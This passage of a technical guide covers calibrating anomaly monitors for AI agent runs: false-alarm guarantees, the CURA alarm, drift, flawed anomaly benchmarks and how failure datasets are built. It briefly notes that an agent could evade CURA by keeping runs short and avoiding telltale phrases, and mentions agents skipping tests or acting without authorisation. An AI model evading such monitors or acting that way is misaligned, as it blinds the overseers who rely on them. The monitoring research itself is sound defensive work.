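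However, the 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. The highest score in any one set may happen to be low, which would cause more false alarms. With 99 runs, the true false-alarm rate has a 37% chance of being above 1% and a 5% chance of being above 3%.

A stricter guarantee limits the false-alarm rate with a stated confidence. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes both options. If the true rate were *α* or more, *n* independent normal runs would all pass without an alarm with probability at most (1 − *α*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 0.05, so

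*n* ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − *α*).

For a limit of 1%, this gives 299 normal runs with no alarm. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, derive the same formula for agent runs. The operator can tolerate a few alarms among the calibration runs if there are more of them:

| Limit on the false-alarm rate | Runs needed with no alarm | With one alarm | With two alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
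| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Collecting only the minimum of 299 runs lowers the detection rate, because a threshold at the highest of 299 scores gives an average false-alarm rate of 0.33%, well below the 1% limit. Suppose a monitor detects 80% of bad runs at exactly 1% false alarms, and scores follow bell curves. It would detect only about 60% on average with the threshold from 299 runs, and about 70% with a threshold at the third-highest of 628 scores.

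With too few runs, no threshold can be shown to meet the false-alarm limit. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent normal units, too few even for a 10% limit, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao reports this as an abstention, not as a false-alarm rate of zero.

Coarse scores cause a similar problem. In *PrefixGuard* (2026), 25 of 48 trained monitors raised no alarm on any test run at a 10% limit. So many successful runs had reached the highest risk level that any permitted threshold had to lie above it. A language-model judge that rates runs from 1 to 5 would fail in the same way if it gave a 5 to more than the permitted share of normal runs.

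### Learn-then-Test

Operators often want to try many thresholds on the same calibration runs. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) tests, for each threshold, the hypothesis that its false-alarm rate exceeds the limit *α*. Rejecting this hypothesis certifies the threshold. If a threshold raises *a* alarms on *n* independent normal runs, the *p*-value is the probability of seeing *a* or fewer alarms when the true rate is *α*.

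The operator must fix the order of the thresholds before looking at the calibration data. Testing starts with the highest threshold and moves down while the *p*-value stays at or below 0.05. At the first failure, the operator stops and uses the last threshold that passed. False alarms never become less common as the threshold falls, so the procedure can choose an unacceptable threshold only if the first unacceptable one passes its test. The chance of that is at most 5%, however many thresholds are on the list.

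Without a fixed order, the operator would have to correct for the number of tests. With 100 candidates, for example, dividing 0.05 by 100 would raise the minimum number of runs for a 1% limit from 299 to 757.

For a single threshold, Learn-then-Test gives essentially the same answer as the table above. It is more useful when a monitor has several settings, such as a CUSUM's allowance and a separate threshold for each time scale.

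### Betting against a run

Anytime-valid tests control false alarms at every step, however long the run lasts. One version works like a gambler who starts with one coin and bets that the run is abnormal. At each step, the monitor converts the score into a *p*-value, the share of normal scores that are at least as high, and multiplies the gambler's money by 0.5/√*p*. A *p*-value of 0.01 multiplies the money by five, 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and 1 halves it.

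In a normal run, every *p*-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely and the average multiplier is 1, so the game is fair. Mathematicians call the gambler's money in this game a betting martingale. Ville's inequality (1939) states that a gambler who starts with one coin has a probability of at most *α* of ever reaching 1/*α* coins. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 1%, the monitor raises an alarm when the gambler's money reaches 100 coins.

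The guarantee holds only if the game is fair, meaning that the *p*-values stay evenly spread whatever happened earlier in the run. Neighbouring steps that resemble each other violate this condition. The gambler also loses money during normal stretches. After 100 normal steps with this bet, typically only a few billionths of a coin remain, and if a drift starts then, the gambler must first win back the loss. A CUSUM avoids this by resetting at zero. Smaller bets lose less, but the winnings also grow more slowly when something goes wrong.

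Sadhuka and colleagues bet with the likelihood ratio between failed and successful runs. With exact probabilities, the evidence grows as fast as it can under any fair bet. In practice they had to estimate the ratio from labelled runs, so the guarantee no longer held. On the question-answering test HotpotQA, a variant of the 1/*α* rule had a false alarm rate of 41%, above the 40% limit.

They therefore treated the estimated ratio as an ordinary score and set the threshold using the highest value from each successful run. On HotpotQA, this detected 78% of failures with 31% false alarms, while the same calibration on the original scores detected 36% of failures with 12% false alarms. These false-alarm limits are much too loose for most monitors, but calibrating on whole runs kept the false-alarm rate within the limit even though the ratio was only an estimate.

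### The CURA alarm

Kumar and colleagues used Learn-then-Test to set the threshold for CURA, their monitor of a computer-use agent. The agent, built on the model Qwen3.7-plus, fully solved 290 of the 361 desktop tasks, which come from the OSWorld benchmark, and claimed success in 64 of its 71 failures. CURA computes six signals at each step:

| Signal | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Changes of approach | Share of the last ten steps whose reasoning has phrases such as "not working" |
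| Unusual step | Departure from successful steps of the same type in duration, screen change, output and reasoning length |
| Screen surprise | Difference between the next screen and a prediction learned from successful runs |
| Output tokens | Amount of text the agent generated |
| Spread of screens | How evenly the agent's visits are spread over different screens |
| Screen novelty | Difference from earlier screens, with the sign reversed |

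The equally weighted sum of these signals goes into a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5. Only successful runs are necessary for fitting it and setting the threshold. Kumar and colleagues chose thresholds at 95% confidence for three limits:

| Limit | False alarms | Failures detected | Median steps from alarm to end | False alarms, held-out runs | Failures detected, held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
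| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 | 1.9% | 24% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 | 5.6% | 41% |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 | 14.0% | 56% |

The false-alarm rates in the second column come from the same successful runs that set the thresholds. To test on held-out runs, Kumar and colleagues randomly split the successes into three sets 200 times and refitted everything each time. The false-alarm rate exceeded its limit in 2.0%, 4.5% and 6.5% of these splits, close to the 5% the guarantee allows. The actual rates are below the limits because certification requires a margin. For example, with 290 normal runs, a threshold passes the test for a 10% limit only if it produces at most 20 false alarms, or 6.9%.

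Two simpler alarms, a CUSUM of the token count and a content-blind rule that raised an alarm at step 40, went through the same calibration. At the 10% limit, each detected 34% of failures with 6.9% false alarms, compared with CURA's 41% in the held-out test. This comparison favors the simpler alarms because their figures weren't held out. When CURA's figure isn't held out either, it detects 42.3% of failures against their 33.8%, or six more failures out of 71. CURA's lead over the token count on finished runs was not significant (AUROC 0.828 against 0.802), so the case for using CURA depends on these live alarms.

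CURA mostly catches failures in long runs. Its median warning was 31 steps, while the median failed run lasted only 23. It detected 17 of 28 failures on tasks that involved several applications, two of nine in the browser, and none of the five in the document editor and media player. In the failures it missed, the agent typically finished quickly and confidently with a wrong result.

Kumar and colleagues also tried a betting martingale. With the false alarm rate limited to 10%, the measured rate was 9.7%. The martingale raised alarms earlier but detected fewer failures.

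### What the guarantee omits

A certified threshold limits false alarms, but it doesn't guarantee a detection rate or that the agent's work is correct or safe. Even a monitor that produced random scores could meet the same guarantee. Kumar and colleagues tested an agent that was not trying to evade the monitor, and they warn that an agent could evade it by keeping runs short and avoiding the telltale phrases.

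The limit also applies to the average across all normal runs, so some kinds of task can have many more false alarms than others. At the 10% limit, CURA raised false alarms on 10.8% of successful runs that used several applications and on none of the 20 successful runs in the image editor. In Gao's AgentDojo test, a text monitor had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on Slack tasks. An operator who needs a guarantee for each kind of task has to collect enough normal runs of each.

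The 95% confidence applies to one calibration. If an operator recalibrates every month and each calibration has a 5% chance of missing its limit, the chance of at least one miss in a year is 46%.

### When the agent or its tasks change

All these guarantees assume that future normal runs resemble the calibration runs. When Kumar and colleagues applied the frozen monitor to runs with a stronger planning model, the monitor's false-alarm rate tripled and its AUROC was 0.717. They used that planner on tasks the original agent had failed, so harder tasks may explain part of the increase in false alarms.

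When Dubey moved a monitor from Qwen2.5 7B to Llama 3.1 8B, a different model family, the monitor did worse still. Recalibration raised its AUROC on Llama from 0.527 to 0.885. A new threshold alone could not have done this, because the monitor had to relearn what normal steps look like.

New tasks alone can invalidate a threshold. In Gao's AgentDojo test, the calibration and test sets used the same model and type of attack but different user tasks. An activation probe's threshold, certified at a 10% false-alarm rate, raised false alarms on 14 of 75 new cases (18.7%). A rate that high would occur only about 0.2% of the time if the two sets came from the same distribution.

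How well an activation probe works after a model update depends on the type of update. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models and retested them after updates. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, did so in 43% to 54% of cases. In a follow-up test, realigning the new activations with the old ones, without any labels, repaired all 111 damaged probes. Duan used single prompts, so the threshold for complete agent runs would still need checking.

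An operator should therefore recalibrate after changing the model, its fine-tuning, the sampling temperature, the tools, the mix of tasks or the limit on run length. Unannounced changes are harder to notice, but regular checks can reveal them. If a threshold has a true false-alarm rate of 1%, it has less than a 2% chance of flagging six or more of 200 new runs that reviewers have confirmed as normal.

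Xie suggests that after such a change, the operator may need to suspend the old guarantee and build a new one. An operator with 10,000 runs a day can collect 299 runs in under an hour, though reviewing them takes longer. At 20 runs a day, collecting them takes 15 days.

Fixed checks can help in the meantime. Dubey wrote checks that recompute an agent's stated total from its tool results and confirm that the agent made every required call. Without adjustment, they caught all 110 of Llama 3.1 8B's failures and flagged none of its ten successful runs. Such checks work only for tasks whose results a program can recompute.

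### Keeping bad runs out of the normal set

Unnoticed bad runs in the reference data usually make a monitor less sensitive instead of causing false alarms, because their high scores raise the threshold. In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) prove this for cases where bad examples generally score higher than normal ones, and find the same pattern in nine datasets.

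Suppose a calibration set of 1,000 runs contains five bad runs, which have the five highest scores. The operator wants a 1% false-alarm rate, so they set the threshold at the tenth-highest score.

| Treatment of the ten highest-scoring runs | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Keep all ten | about 0.5% |
| Delete all ten | about 1.5% |
| Review them and delete only the five bad ones | about 1.0% |

Deleting every suspicious run also removes normal runs with high scores, which makes normal behaviour look more uniform than it is. Bashari and colleagues recommend spending a limited review budget on the runs with the highest scores and removing only those confirmed to be bad.

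This review will miss bad runs with low scores, such as those that drift too slowly for the monitor to detect. These runs do little harm to the threshold. Even if 100 of the 1,000 runs were bad and scored below every normal run, the false-alarm rate would rise only to about 1.1%. They can do more damage in the set used to train the monitor on normal behaviour, so reviewers should also read a random sample of runs from that set. Selecting only successful runs is not enough, because an agent can complete a task after blind retries or an unauthorised action.

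### Recalibration that hides drift

Frequent automatic recalibration can hide the slow changes that a monitor should detect. Suppose the scores of an operator's runs rise by 0.1 standard deviations a week because the agents are gradually getting worse. After 20 weeks, a threshold that originally flagged 1% of runs would flag about 37%. If the operator instead reset the threshold every week using the previous week's runs, it would flag only 1.3%. The alarm rate stays low because the runs used to set each new threshold already include all but the last week's deterioration.

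Helm and colleagues produced this effect with five simulated agents that exchanged answers to questions. From step 400, one agent began to reply with a fixed phrase instead of an answer, eventually 75% of the time. Their control chart took its baseline from the previous 200 steps. When the agent changed over ten steps, the chart raised several alarms in a row. When the same change took 800 steps, the baseline moved with it and the readings stayed mostly within the limits, while the other agents' accuracy fell and did not recover. But a fixed baseline raised repeated alarms on a group without such an agent, where the agents' knowledge was changing as intended.

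An operator can reduce this risk by recalibrating only after a known change or a review, and by keeping the original normal runs and threshold for comparison. If the old threshold flags far more runs than the new one, the operator should find out why before accepting the change. The operator can also rescore a stored set of known bad runs with the current monitor and test each new threshold on them. A drop in the detection rate is a sign that recalibration has made the monitor less sensitive. But when the agent's model changes, the stored runs may no longer resemble its failures, and the operator needs new examples.

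## Checking whether a time-series benchmark is sound

Many methods for choosing windows and finding discords come from research on other kinds of series, such as heartbeats, server loads and sensor readings. Researchers compare these methods on public benchmarks, which are collections of series with the anomalous points labelled. A high score is good evidence only if the labels are right and the anomalies are hard enough to detect that good detectors score better than poor ones.

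Wu and Keogh began the main dispute over these benchmarks with a 2020 paper, which they revised in 2022. They examined four popular collections, published by Yahoo, the software company Numenta, NASA and the developers of the OmniAnomaly detector. (Most papers call the last collection SMD, for Server Machine Dataset.) They concluded that most of the series have at least one of four flaws: the anomalies are too easy to find, take up too much of the series, have wrong labels or cluster near the end.

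### Solving a series with one line of code

Wu and Keogh call a problem trivial if a single line of standard MATLAB code solves it. The line may use basic operations such as averages, maxima and differences, but not built-in clustering or classification functions, or functions written for the purpose. Most of the Yahoo series yield to a line that flags point *t* when

|*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁| > *u* · *m*ₜ + *c* · *s*ₜ + *b*.

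The left side is the size of the change from one value to the next. On the right, *m*ₜ is the average size of such changes in a window of *k* points, and *s*ₜ is their standard deviation. The switch *u* is 1 to include the average or 0 to leave it out. The factor *c* sets how many standard deviations to add, and *b* is a fixed offset. In a window where the changes average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, the settings *u* = 1, *c* = 3 and *b* = 0.5 flag any change larger than 5.5. A second version of the line keeps the sign of each change, so it detects upward jumps.

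These one-liners solved 316 of the 367 Yahoo series (86.1%). For 193 of them, *b* was enough without the average or the standard deviation. The one-liners did worst on the 67 series from real systems, where they solved 44.

Wu and Keogh searched for *k*, *c* and *b* separately for each series, using the labels to judge each setting. An operator doesn't have the labels beforehand, so 86.1% is not the accuracy of a deployable detector. But the result shows how easy the series are. If *b* alone solves a series, every labelled jump is larger than every unlabelled one. Any detector that responds to sudden jumps should then rank the anomalies first, so success on that series is not evidence that a complicated detector is better than a simple one.

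The case against the other three collections relies on examples and estimates instead of a full count. Wu and Keogh judge that one-liners solve most of the 28 SMD problems about as easily. In about half of the NASA series, the anomaly changes the values by many orders of magnitude, and perhaps 10% of the series are mildly challenging.

In *The Elephant in the Room* (2024), Liu and Paparrizos partly defend the older collections, arguing that easy anomalies don't necessarily disqualify a dataset because sophisticated methods sometimes fail even on those. This is a good reason to keep some easy series as a minimum test, but a weaker reason to rank detectors by their average score on a mostly easy collection.

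### Too many anomalies, wrong labels and late failures

In three of the NASA series, one continuous anomaly fills more than half of the test data. If exactly half of a series is anomalous, a detector that flags every point gets an F1 score of 0.67.

Numenta's record of taxi demand in New York from July 2014 to January 2015 illustrates the problem with labels. It has five labelled anomalies: the city's marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that deserve a label just as much, including Independence Day, Labor Day and the protests after a grand jury declined to indict police officers over the death of Eric Garner. They also attribute the "marathon" anomaly to the clocks going back that day. A detector that found all twelve events would have a precision of 42% by the official labels, although every alarm would be reasonable.

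NASA's data contain a clearer inconsistency. In one series from the Mars Science Laboratory mission, the only labeled anomaly is a period when a fluctuating signal freezes. The signal freezes in essentially the same way at two other points, which have no label. Wu and Keogh concede that the labelers may have had information from outside the series, but a detector given only the series cannot reproduce such labels.

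Many anomalies in the Yahoo and NASA collections come near the end of a series, probably because many systems run until they fail and leave no data afterwards. A content-blind rule that always flags the last point therefore has a good chance of being right. Collections of agent runs can have the same weakness.

Wu and Keogh recommended abandoning all four collections and discounting papers that rely mainly on them. They also urged researchers to plot their data, since a plot is enough to reveal all four flaws.

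### Point adjustment

Even with perfect labels, a lenient scoring rule can give a useless detector an excellent score. Point adjustment, introduced in 2018, credits a detector with a whole anomalous segment if it flags at least one point inside it. The rationale is that one alarm during an incident is enough to alert an operator.

Suppose a series has 1,000 points, including one anomaly of 100 points, and a detector flags 5% of all points at random. It has a 99.4% chance of hitting the anomaly at least once. With the expected number of flags and at least one hit, its scores are:

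| | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous points credited | 5 | 100 |
| Normal points flagged | 45 | 45 |
| Precision | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Detection rate | 0.05 | 1 |
| F1 | 0.07 | 0.82 |

The adjustment adds 95 correct detections at points the detector never flagged and leaves the number of false alarms unchanged, so it inflates precision as well as the detection rate.

Researchers often use the labels to find the threshold that gives the highest F1, then report that F1. If the detector in this example gives every point a random score, the best threshold is just below the highest score inside the anomaly. On average, about nine of the 900 normal points score higher, so the adjusted F1 is about 0.96.

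*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim et al., 2021) showed in theory and in experiments that random scores can match the best published methods under point adjustment. The F1 of random scores approaches 1 as the anomalies get longer. The paper also found that an untrained neural network did about as well as existing methods without point adjustment, so removing the adjustment does not by itself make the older results impressive.

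*Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared random flags with published detectors on data from a water-treatment plant (SWaT), a water-distribution network (WADI, with all 127 sensors) and server machines (SMD). The table gives F1 with point adjustment, then without it.

| Detector | SWaT | WADI | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flags | 0.963 / 0.218 | 0.783 / 0.101 | 0.894 / 0.080 |
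| Anomaly Transformer | 0.941 / 0.765 | 0.560 / 0.209 | 0.923 / 0.426 |
| GDN, a network that models links between sensors | 0.866 / 0.810 | 0.767 / 0.347 | 0.929 / 0.526 |
| PCA reconstruction error | 0.895 / 0.833 | 0.621 / 0.501 | 0.921 / 0.572 |

With point adjustment, random flagging ranked first on SWaT and WADI. MERLIN, a discord search that tries every length, had an F1 score of 0.934 on SWaT with point adjustment and 0.217 without it. Flagging every point in SWaT would also give an unadjusted F1 score of 0.217, because 12.2% of the points are anomalous.

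Without adjustment, principal component analysis (PCA), a linear technique more than a century old, was the best method on all three datasets. It finds the main directions in which the sensors vary together, reconstructs each reading from those directions alone, and uses the error as the anomaly score. Sarfraz and colleagues also trained linear models to copy the outputs of the deep networks. The copy of GDN scored 0.808 on SWaT, compared with 0.810 for GDN itself.

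These results show that high scores on these datasets don't require a deep network, but not that PCA is the best detector for harder problems. Sarfraz and colleagues chose thresholds on the test data for every method, and they consider SWaT unreliable.

### Measures that resist random scores

Kim and colleagues proposed adjusting a segment only if the detector flags at least *K*% of its points. With *K* = 20, random flags on 5% of points would almost never reach that threshold in the example, and F1 would stay at about 0.07. Another variant counts a detection only if it falls within the first few points of an anomaly, which also rewards early detection. For cases where one warning per anomaly is enough, *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends a composite F-score, which counts detections by segment but calculates precision from the original flags. In the example, this gives a detection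 rate of 1, a precision of 0.10 and an F-score of 0.18.

Liu and Paparrizos recommend VUS-PR (volume under the surface of precision and recall). It extends the area under the precision-recall curve by adding a tolerance zone around each labelled anomaly, so a detector that responds slightly early or late still gets partial credit. They found that it changed less than other measures when they shifted the labels in time. Paparrizos helped invent the measure, so an independent check is valuable.

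In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) gave detectors with no skill, such as random values, random walks and regular spikes, up to 41 attempts at each of 250 series and kept the best score. The table shows the share of series on which they reached at least 90% of the best score from six real detectors.

| Measure | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1, which rewards flags close to an anomaly | 11% | 60% | 98% |
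| VUS-ROC, based on the curve behind AUROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |

A typical anomaly in these series covers only 0.34% of the points. Random flags have a precision of about 0.34%, so repeated random attempts barely raise VUS-PR. A random score gets a VUS-ROC of about 0.5 or a little more, but one that wanders slowly may happen to be high throughout the only anomaly. Affiliation F1 is so lenient that a single random attempt has a median score of 0.68.

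Researchers who run a detector with several random seeds and report only the best result exploit the same effect. They can avoid this by reporting a single run or stating how many runs they tried. VUS-PR is safer, but it can still be inflated, as Lyu also found inflated precision-recall scores on Numenta's data after many attempts.

### The UCR archive and TSB-AD

Wu and Keogh offered the UCR Time Series Anomaly Archive as a replacement for the old collections. Each of its 250 series starts with normal data for training and has exactly one anomaly later on. A detector outputs the most likely location of the anomaly, which is scored as right or wrong. The overall result is simple accuracy across all series, so the evaluation needs no threshold or complicated measure.

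Some of the archive's anomalies are natural, and a second source confirms them. For example, an electrocardiogram recorded at the same time as one series of blood-flow readings shows a premature heartbeat. Other anomalies are artificial but plausible. In data from a person with a limp, Wu and Keogh replaced one step of the right foot with a step of the weaker left foot, and nine out of ten volunteers found the change by careful inspection. Wu and Keogh also kept a few easy series so that the archive would cover a range of difficulty.

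Liu and Paparrizos object that almost every real dataset they know has more than one anomaly. If a series contains several unusual stretches but only the most obvious one is labelled, a detector is penalised for choosing another. They also think too many of the archive's anomalies are artificial.

A benchmark with exactly one anomaly in each series also doesn't test whether a detector can recognize a series that has none. Wu and Keogh accept this limitation and suggest testing for false alarms separately. For anyone monitoring agents whose runs are mostly normal, that separate test matters more than accuracy on the benchmark.

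Liu and Paparrizos built a larger benchmark, TSB-AD, with 870 single-channel and 200 multichannel series from 40 datasets. Four people inspected the series and removed those with flawed labels, unrealistic numbers of anomalies or other faults. They used the scores of several detectors to help judge whether labels were plausible. According to *Patch-based Memory Gate Model in Time Series Foundation Model* (2025), TSB-AD keeps 259 of the 367 Yahoo series, 28 of the 58 from Numenta and 228 of the 250 in the UCR archive. Liu and Paparrizos therefore treat the older collections as repairable, although Wu and Keogh consider them beyond repair.

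Using detectors to select the data makes the benchmark partly circular. To extract single channels from larger datasets, Liu and Paparrizos recorded the best score any detector achieved on each channel and kept the channels in the top 40% on every measure. This removes channels where the labelled event isn't visible in the data, but it can also remove real anomalies that are hard to find. They acknowledge that the benchmark depends on the judgement of a few experienced people.

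### Whether simple methods still compete

In the first TSB-AD results, statistical methods took more than half of the top 12 places on single-channel series, with PCA applied to windows in first place. Neural networks did better on series with several channels, where a convolutional network, OmniAnomaly and PCA took the top three places. TimesFM and Chronos, large models pretrained on many series, ranked first and third at detecting isolated anomalous points, but simpler methods beat them on longer anomalous sequences. Liu and Paparrizos suggest that the large models struggle with these sequences because they predict one value at a time from a limited history. A step-by-step predictor misses slow drift in an agent run for a similar reason.

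By 2026, a small neural network had overtaken PCA. The table shows average VUS-PR in Park and Kang's comparison, which includes their own detector, PaAno.

| Detector | Parameters | One channel | Several channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaAno | 0.3 million | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| KAN-AD, a small network | under 0.1 million | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| PCA (on windows for one channel) | – | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| MOMENT, a fine-tuned pretrained model | 110 million | 0.39 | – |
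| PatchTST, a Transformer | 6.9 million | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Anomaly Transformer | 4.8 million | 0.12 | 0.12 |

PCA still beats much larger models, but it no longer ranks first. The Anomaly Transformer, which scored 0.941 on SWaT with point adjustment, does worse here than almost every other method.

A language model can now write a competitive detector. In *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector*, Berghaus (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 edit and test a short program about 100 times in an hour. The search used artificial anomalies inserted into part of the training data instead of real anomaly labels. The single-channel version of the program describes the rhythms in each window with 19 numbers and measures their Mahalanobis distance from normal windows. It repeats this at window lengths that double each time and gives extra weight to the most improbable results.

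This program and its version for several channels together ranked first most often on all four measures in a test on 16 groups of TSB-AD series, ahead of a pretrained model called Time-RCD. The program trains no neural network and needs no graphics processor. The test did not include PaAno, so the two results don't show whether PaAno or this program is better. Five of the 16 groups come from the collections that Wu and Keogh wanted researchers to abandon. On a newer benchmark, TAB, the program led on series with several channels but shared the top places with a classical clustering method on single-channel series.

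Current comparisons regularly include simple methods. *Normality Constraint Learning* (2026) has one-liners among its baselines, and *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) argues for linear models that a direct formula can fit, but also looks for kinds of anomaly that need more complex models. *HieraNTP* (2026) lists recent submissions to the TSB-AD leaderboard, including Yeh's matrix-profile method and CHARM, which compares a pretrained model's representations with their nearest neighbours.

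### Anomalies that only show across channels

A series with several channels can be abnormal even if every channel looks normal by itself. Two pumps that usually run together might run at opposite times, each at its usual speed. Many recent detectors model the relations between channels to catch such cases, but the popular benchmarks seem to contain few of them.

Wenig, Schmidl and Papenbrock, in *Anomaly Detectors for Multivariate Time Series*, compared seven detectors that read one channel at a time with six that read all channels together. The single-channel detectors generally did better on 14 multivariate collections. This comparison somewhat favours them, because it takes the best result from each group and each single-channel detector had three ways to combine its channels. Wenig and colleagues also made a closer comparison, between single-channel and joint versions of *k*-means clustering.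 The joint version was usually only slightly better on the existing collections. On their own artificial data, where one channel jumps at the wrong time relative to the others, the joint version's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.622, compared with 0.016 for the single-channel version.

In *Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series Benchmarks Are Mostly Univariate*, Pinet, Cumin and colleagues (2026) tested whether, during each labelled anomaly, any channel moved more than three standard deviations from its average over the preceding 300 normal points, and whether the correlation between any two channels changed by more than 0.1. Among 373 anomalies of at least ten points in eight benchmarks, none showed such a change in correlation without such a move in at least one channel. With the strictest thresholds they tried, at most 34 did.

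However, the single-channel test is easy to pass because one extreme value in one channel is enough. If 38 independent channels followed bell curves, a normal stretch of 100 points would contain about ten such values. Pinet and colleagues checked the method on artificial anomalies that affect only the relations between channels, and it classified 99.2% of them correctly. But those channels were smooth waves with a little noise, which rarely produce extreme values by chance. Applying the test to normal stretches of the real data would show how often it passes without an anomaly.

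Their measure of how long the departures last is more convincing. In six of the eight benchmarks, at least one channel was beyond three standard deviations for an average of 79% to 100% of the points in an anomaly. With 38 channels, chance alone would produce this at about 10% of points. The averages were 42% and 23% for the two NASA datasets, where almost all channels are binary and the test works poorly. A matrix profile of single channels still found 64 of the 74 anomalies in those datasets.

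Pinet and colleagues also modified CrossAD, a recent detector that reads channels separately, to read them together. The joint version did not improve results on any of seven real benchmarks, and on one its VUS-PR fell from 0.62 to 0.08. The comparisons on the two NASA datasets are uninformative because the test used only one channel of each.

Relations between channels can still matter in practice. In an agent's step record, a large code change and a very short test run may each be normal, but together they suggest that the agent skipped most of the tests. A high score on these benchmarks is not evidence that a detector would notice this combination. Pinet and colleagues call for new datasets labeled with the channels that carry each anomaly. A comparison in *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026) shows that TSB-AD has no such labels.

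## Testing a monitor on agent runs

Collections of agent runs can have the same faults as time-series benchmarks, including wrong labels and anomalies that a trivial rule can find. A fair test needs bad runs with a known onset and normal runs that are otherwise similar. Researchers obtain bad runs by several methods, each of which can leave clues that a monitor could exploit.

### Where bad runs come from

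| Source | How researchers know the onset | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Altering a finished good run | They choose the step | The edit may leave clues, such as extra steps |
| Injecting a fault while the agent works | They choose the step | Someone has to invent the faults, and some kinds can't be injected |
| Collecting natural failures | People, language models or replay have to find it | Failures may be few, and some have no clear onset |

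Altering finished runs is fast because nobody has to run an agent, but someone has to invent the steps that follow the change. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* that real agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs after a first mistake. A language model told to write steps consistent with the error will not produce such recoveries.

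Injecting faults into a live run shows how the agent really reacts. Dubey did this by corrupting tool results, changing the goal, trapping the agent in loops and setting off chains of tool errors. The measured detection rate depends strongly on which faults are chosen. Across the datasets, the monitor detected 48% to 100% of loops but at most 20% of cases in which a tool returned the wrong document. Dubey could not inject fabrication because the agent has to invent the figure itself.

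Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) combined these methods in *AgentForesight* to build AFTraj-2K, the outside collection on which Dubey tested the monitor. It has 1,158 good runs and 1,114 failures, with an average of 11.5 turns per run. Injected errors caused 580 of the 644 failures in maths and coding, while 322 of the 470 failures in web research and other tool-based tasks were natural. Zhang and colleagues kept a run with an injected error only if it failed, so the collection leaves out injected errors from which the agents recovered. For natural failures, language models proposed the decisive step, and a majority of further checks had to confirm it.

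### Altered runs in TrajAD and Trajectory Guard

Liu and colleagues built the data for TrajAD from 37,625 expert runs covering maths, reasoning, coding, web navigation and simulated physical tasks. They used a model to discard runs with faulty reasoning, which left 34,436, and then produced 31,742 altered copies. About a third of the copies fail because of a wrong thought or tool call, about a third contain loops or detours, and about a third continue although the task is impossible or already complete.

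The trained detector had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for normal and anomalous runs) of 81.8%, compared with 70.4% for the same model without training. It located the error in 53.8% of cases, compared with 5.5% for the untrained model. When Liu and colleagues left the simulated physical tasks out of training, detection on those tasks hardly changed, but the share of errors located fell from 52.5% to 38.3%.

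Liu and colleagues don't report how well a rule would do if it picked a step without reading the run, although they had evidence that such a rule might do well. In preliminary tests, models located up to about 71.5% of errors, often by guessing the step number without identifying the error. The final measure therefore also requires a description that resembles the faulty step. This makes guessing harder, but it doesn't show how often a guess would name the right step. They also preferred to alter steps in the middle of runs, which favours a rule that always names the middle step.

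The altered runs may contain other clues. A language model wrote everything after the altered step, so the model's style could distinguish these runs from the originals. Each altered run is also nearly identical to its original, which is a good run. Liu and colleagues reserved 10% of the runs from each task for testing, but they don't mention keeping each altered run in the same set as its original. If they didn't, about nine in ten altered test runs would have their original in the training data.

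For Trajectory Guard, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three invalid steps into good runs from two public collections. The detector reached an F1 of 0.88 on one collection and 0.94 on the other. Gemini Flash 1.5, used as a judge, scored slightly higher on the two combined (0.95 against 0.92) but took almost 20 times as long per run.

Advani doesn't report a content-blind rule either, and run length is an obvious candidate. In both of the paper's example pairs, the altered run is two steps longer than the original. If good runs were equally likely to have any length from four to eight steps, and GPT-5 were equally likely to add one, two or three, ranking runs by length alone would give an AUROC of 0.81.

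Advani also tested the detector on two outside collections, where it caught 86% of 3,802 security failures and 92% of 184 multi-agent failures. Neither test included normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Two of the language-model judges did score 100% on the multi-agent failures, but we can't tell whether they recognised the failures or would flag almost any run.

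### Labelling natural failures

Rahman and colleagues had people label mistakes in long agent runs on software, terminal and scientific tasks. A step counted as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence available at the time and led away from any path that could still solve the task. Two annotators worked independently, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between the first two, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step was the first mistake.

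But in about 43% of failed runs, the failure built up gradually, and no single step was the turning point. A label for the first mistake can't describe those runs, which are the ones a slow monitor should catch.

Replay can substitute for human judgement when a program can restore the state of the task. Naagarajan and Streif used it on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, which grades a run by the final state of a database. At each point in a failed run, a program applies the correct changes and checks whether the database can still reach the required state. If the database can reach that state before a step but not after it, the step made the failure unavoidable.

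Replay found such a step in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). The share was 36% for airline tasks and 2% for shop tasks. In the other 530 failures, the correct changes would still have worked at the end, because the agent had stopped without finishing. Naagarajan and Streif labeled these failures at the point where the agent gave up, at or near the end of the run.

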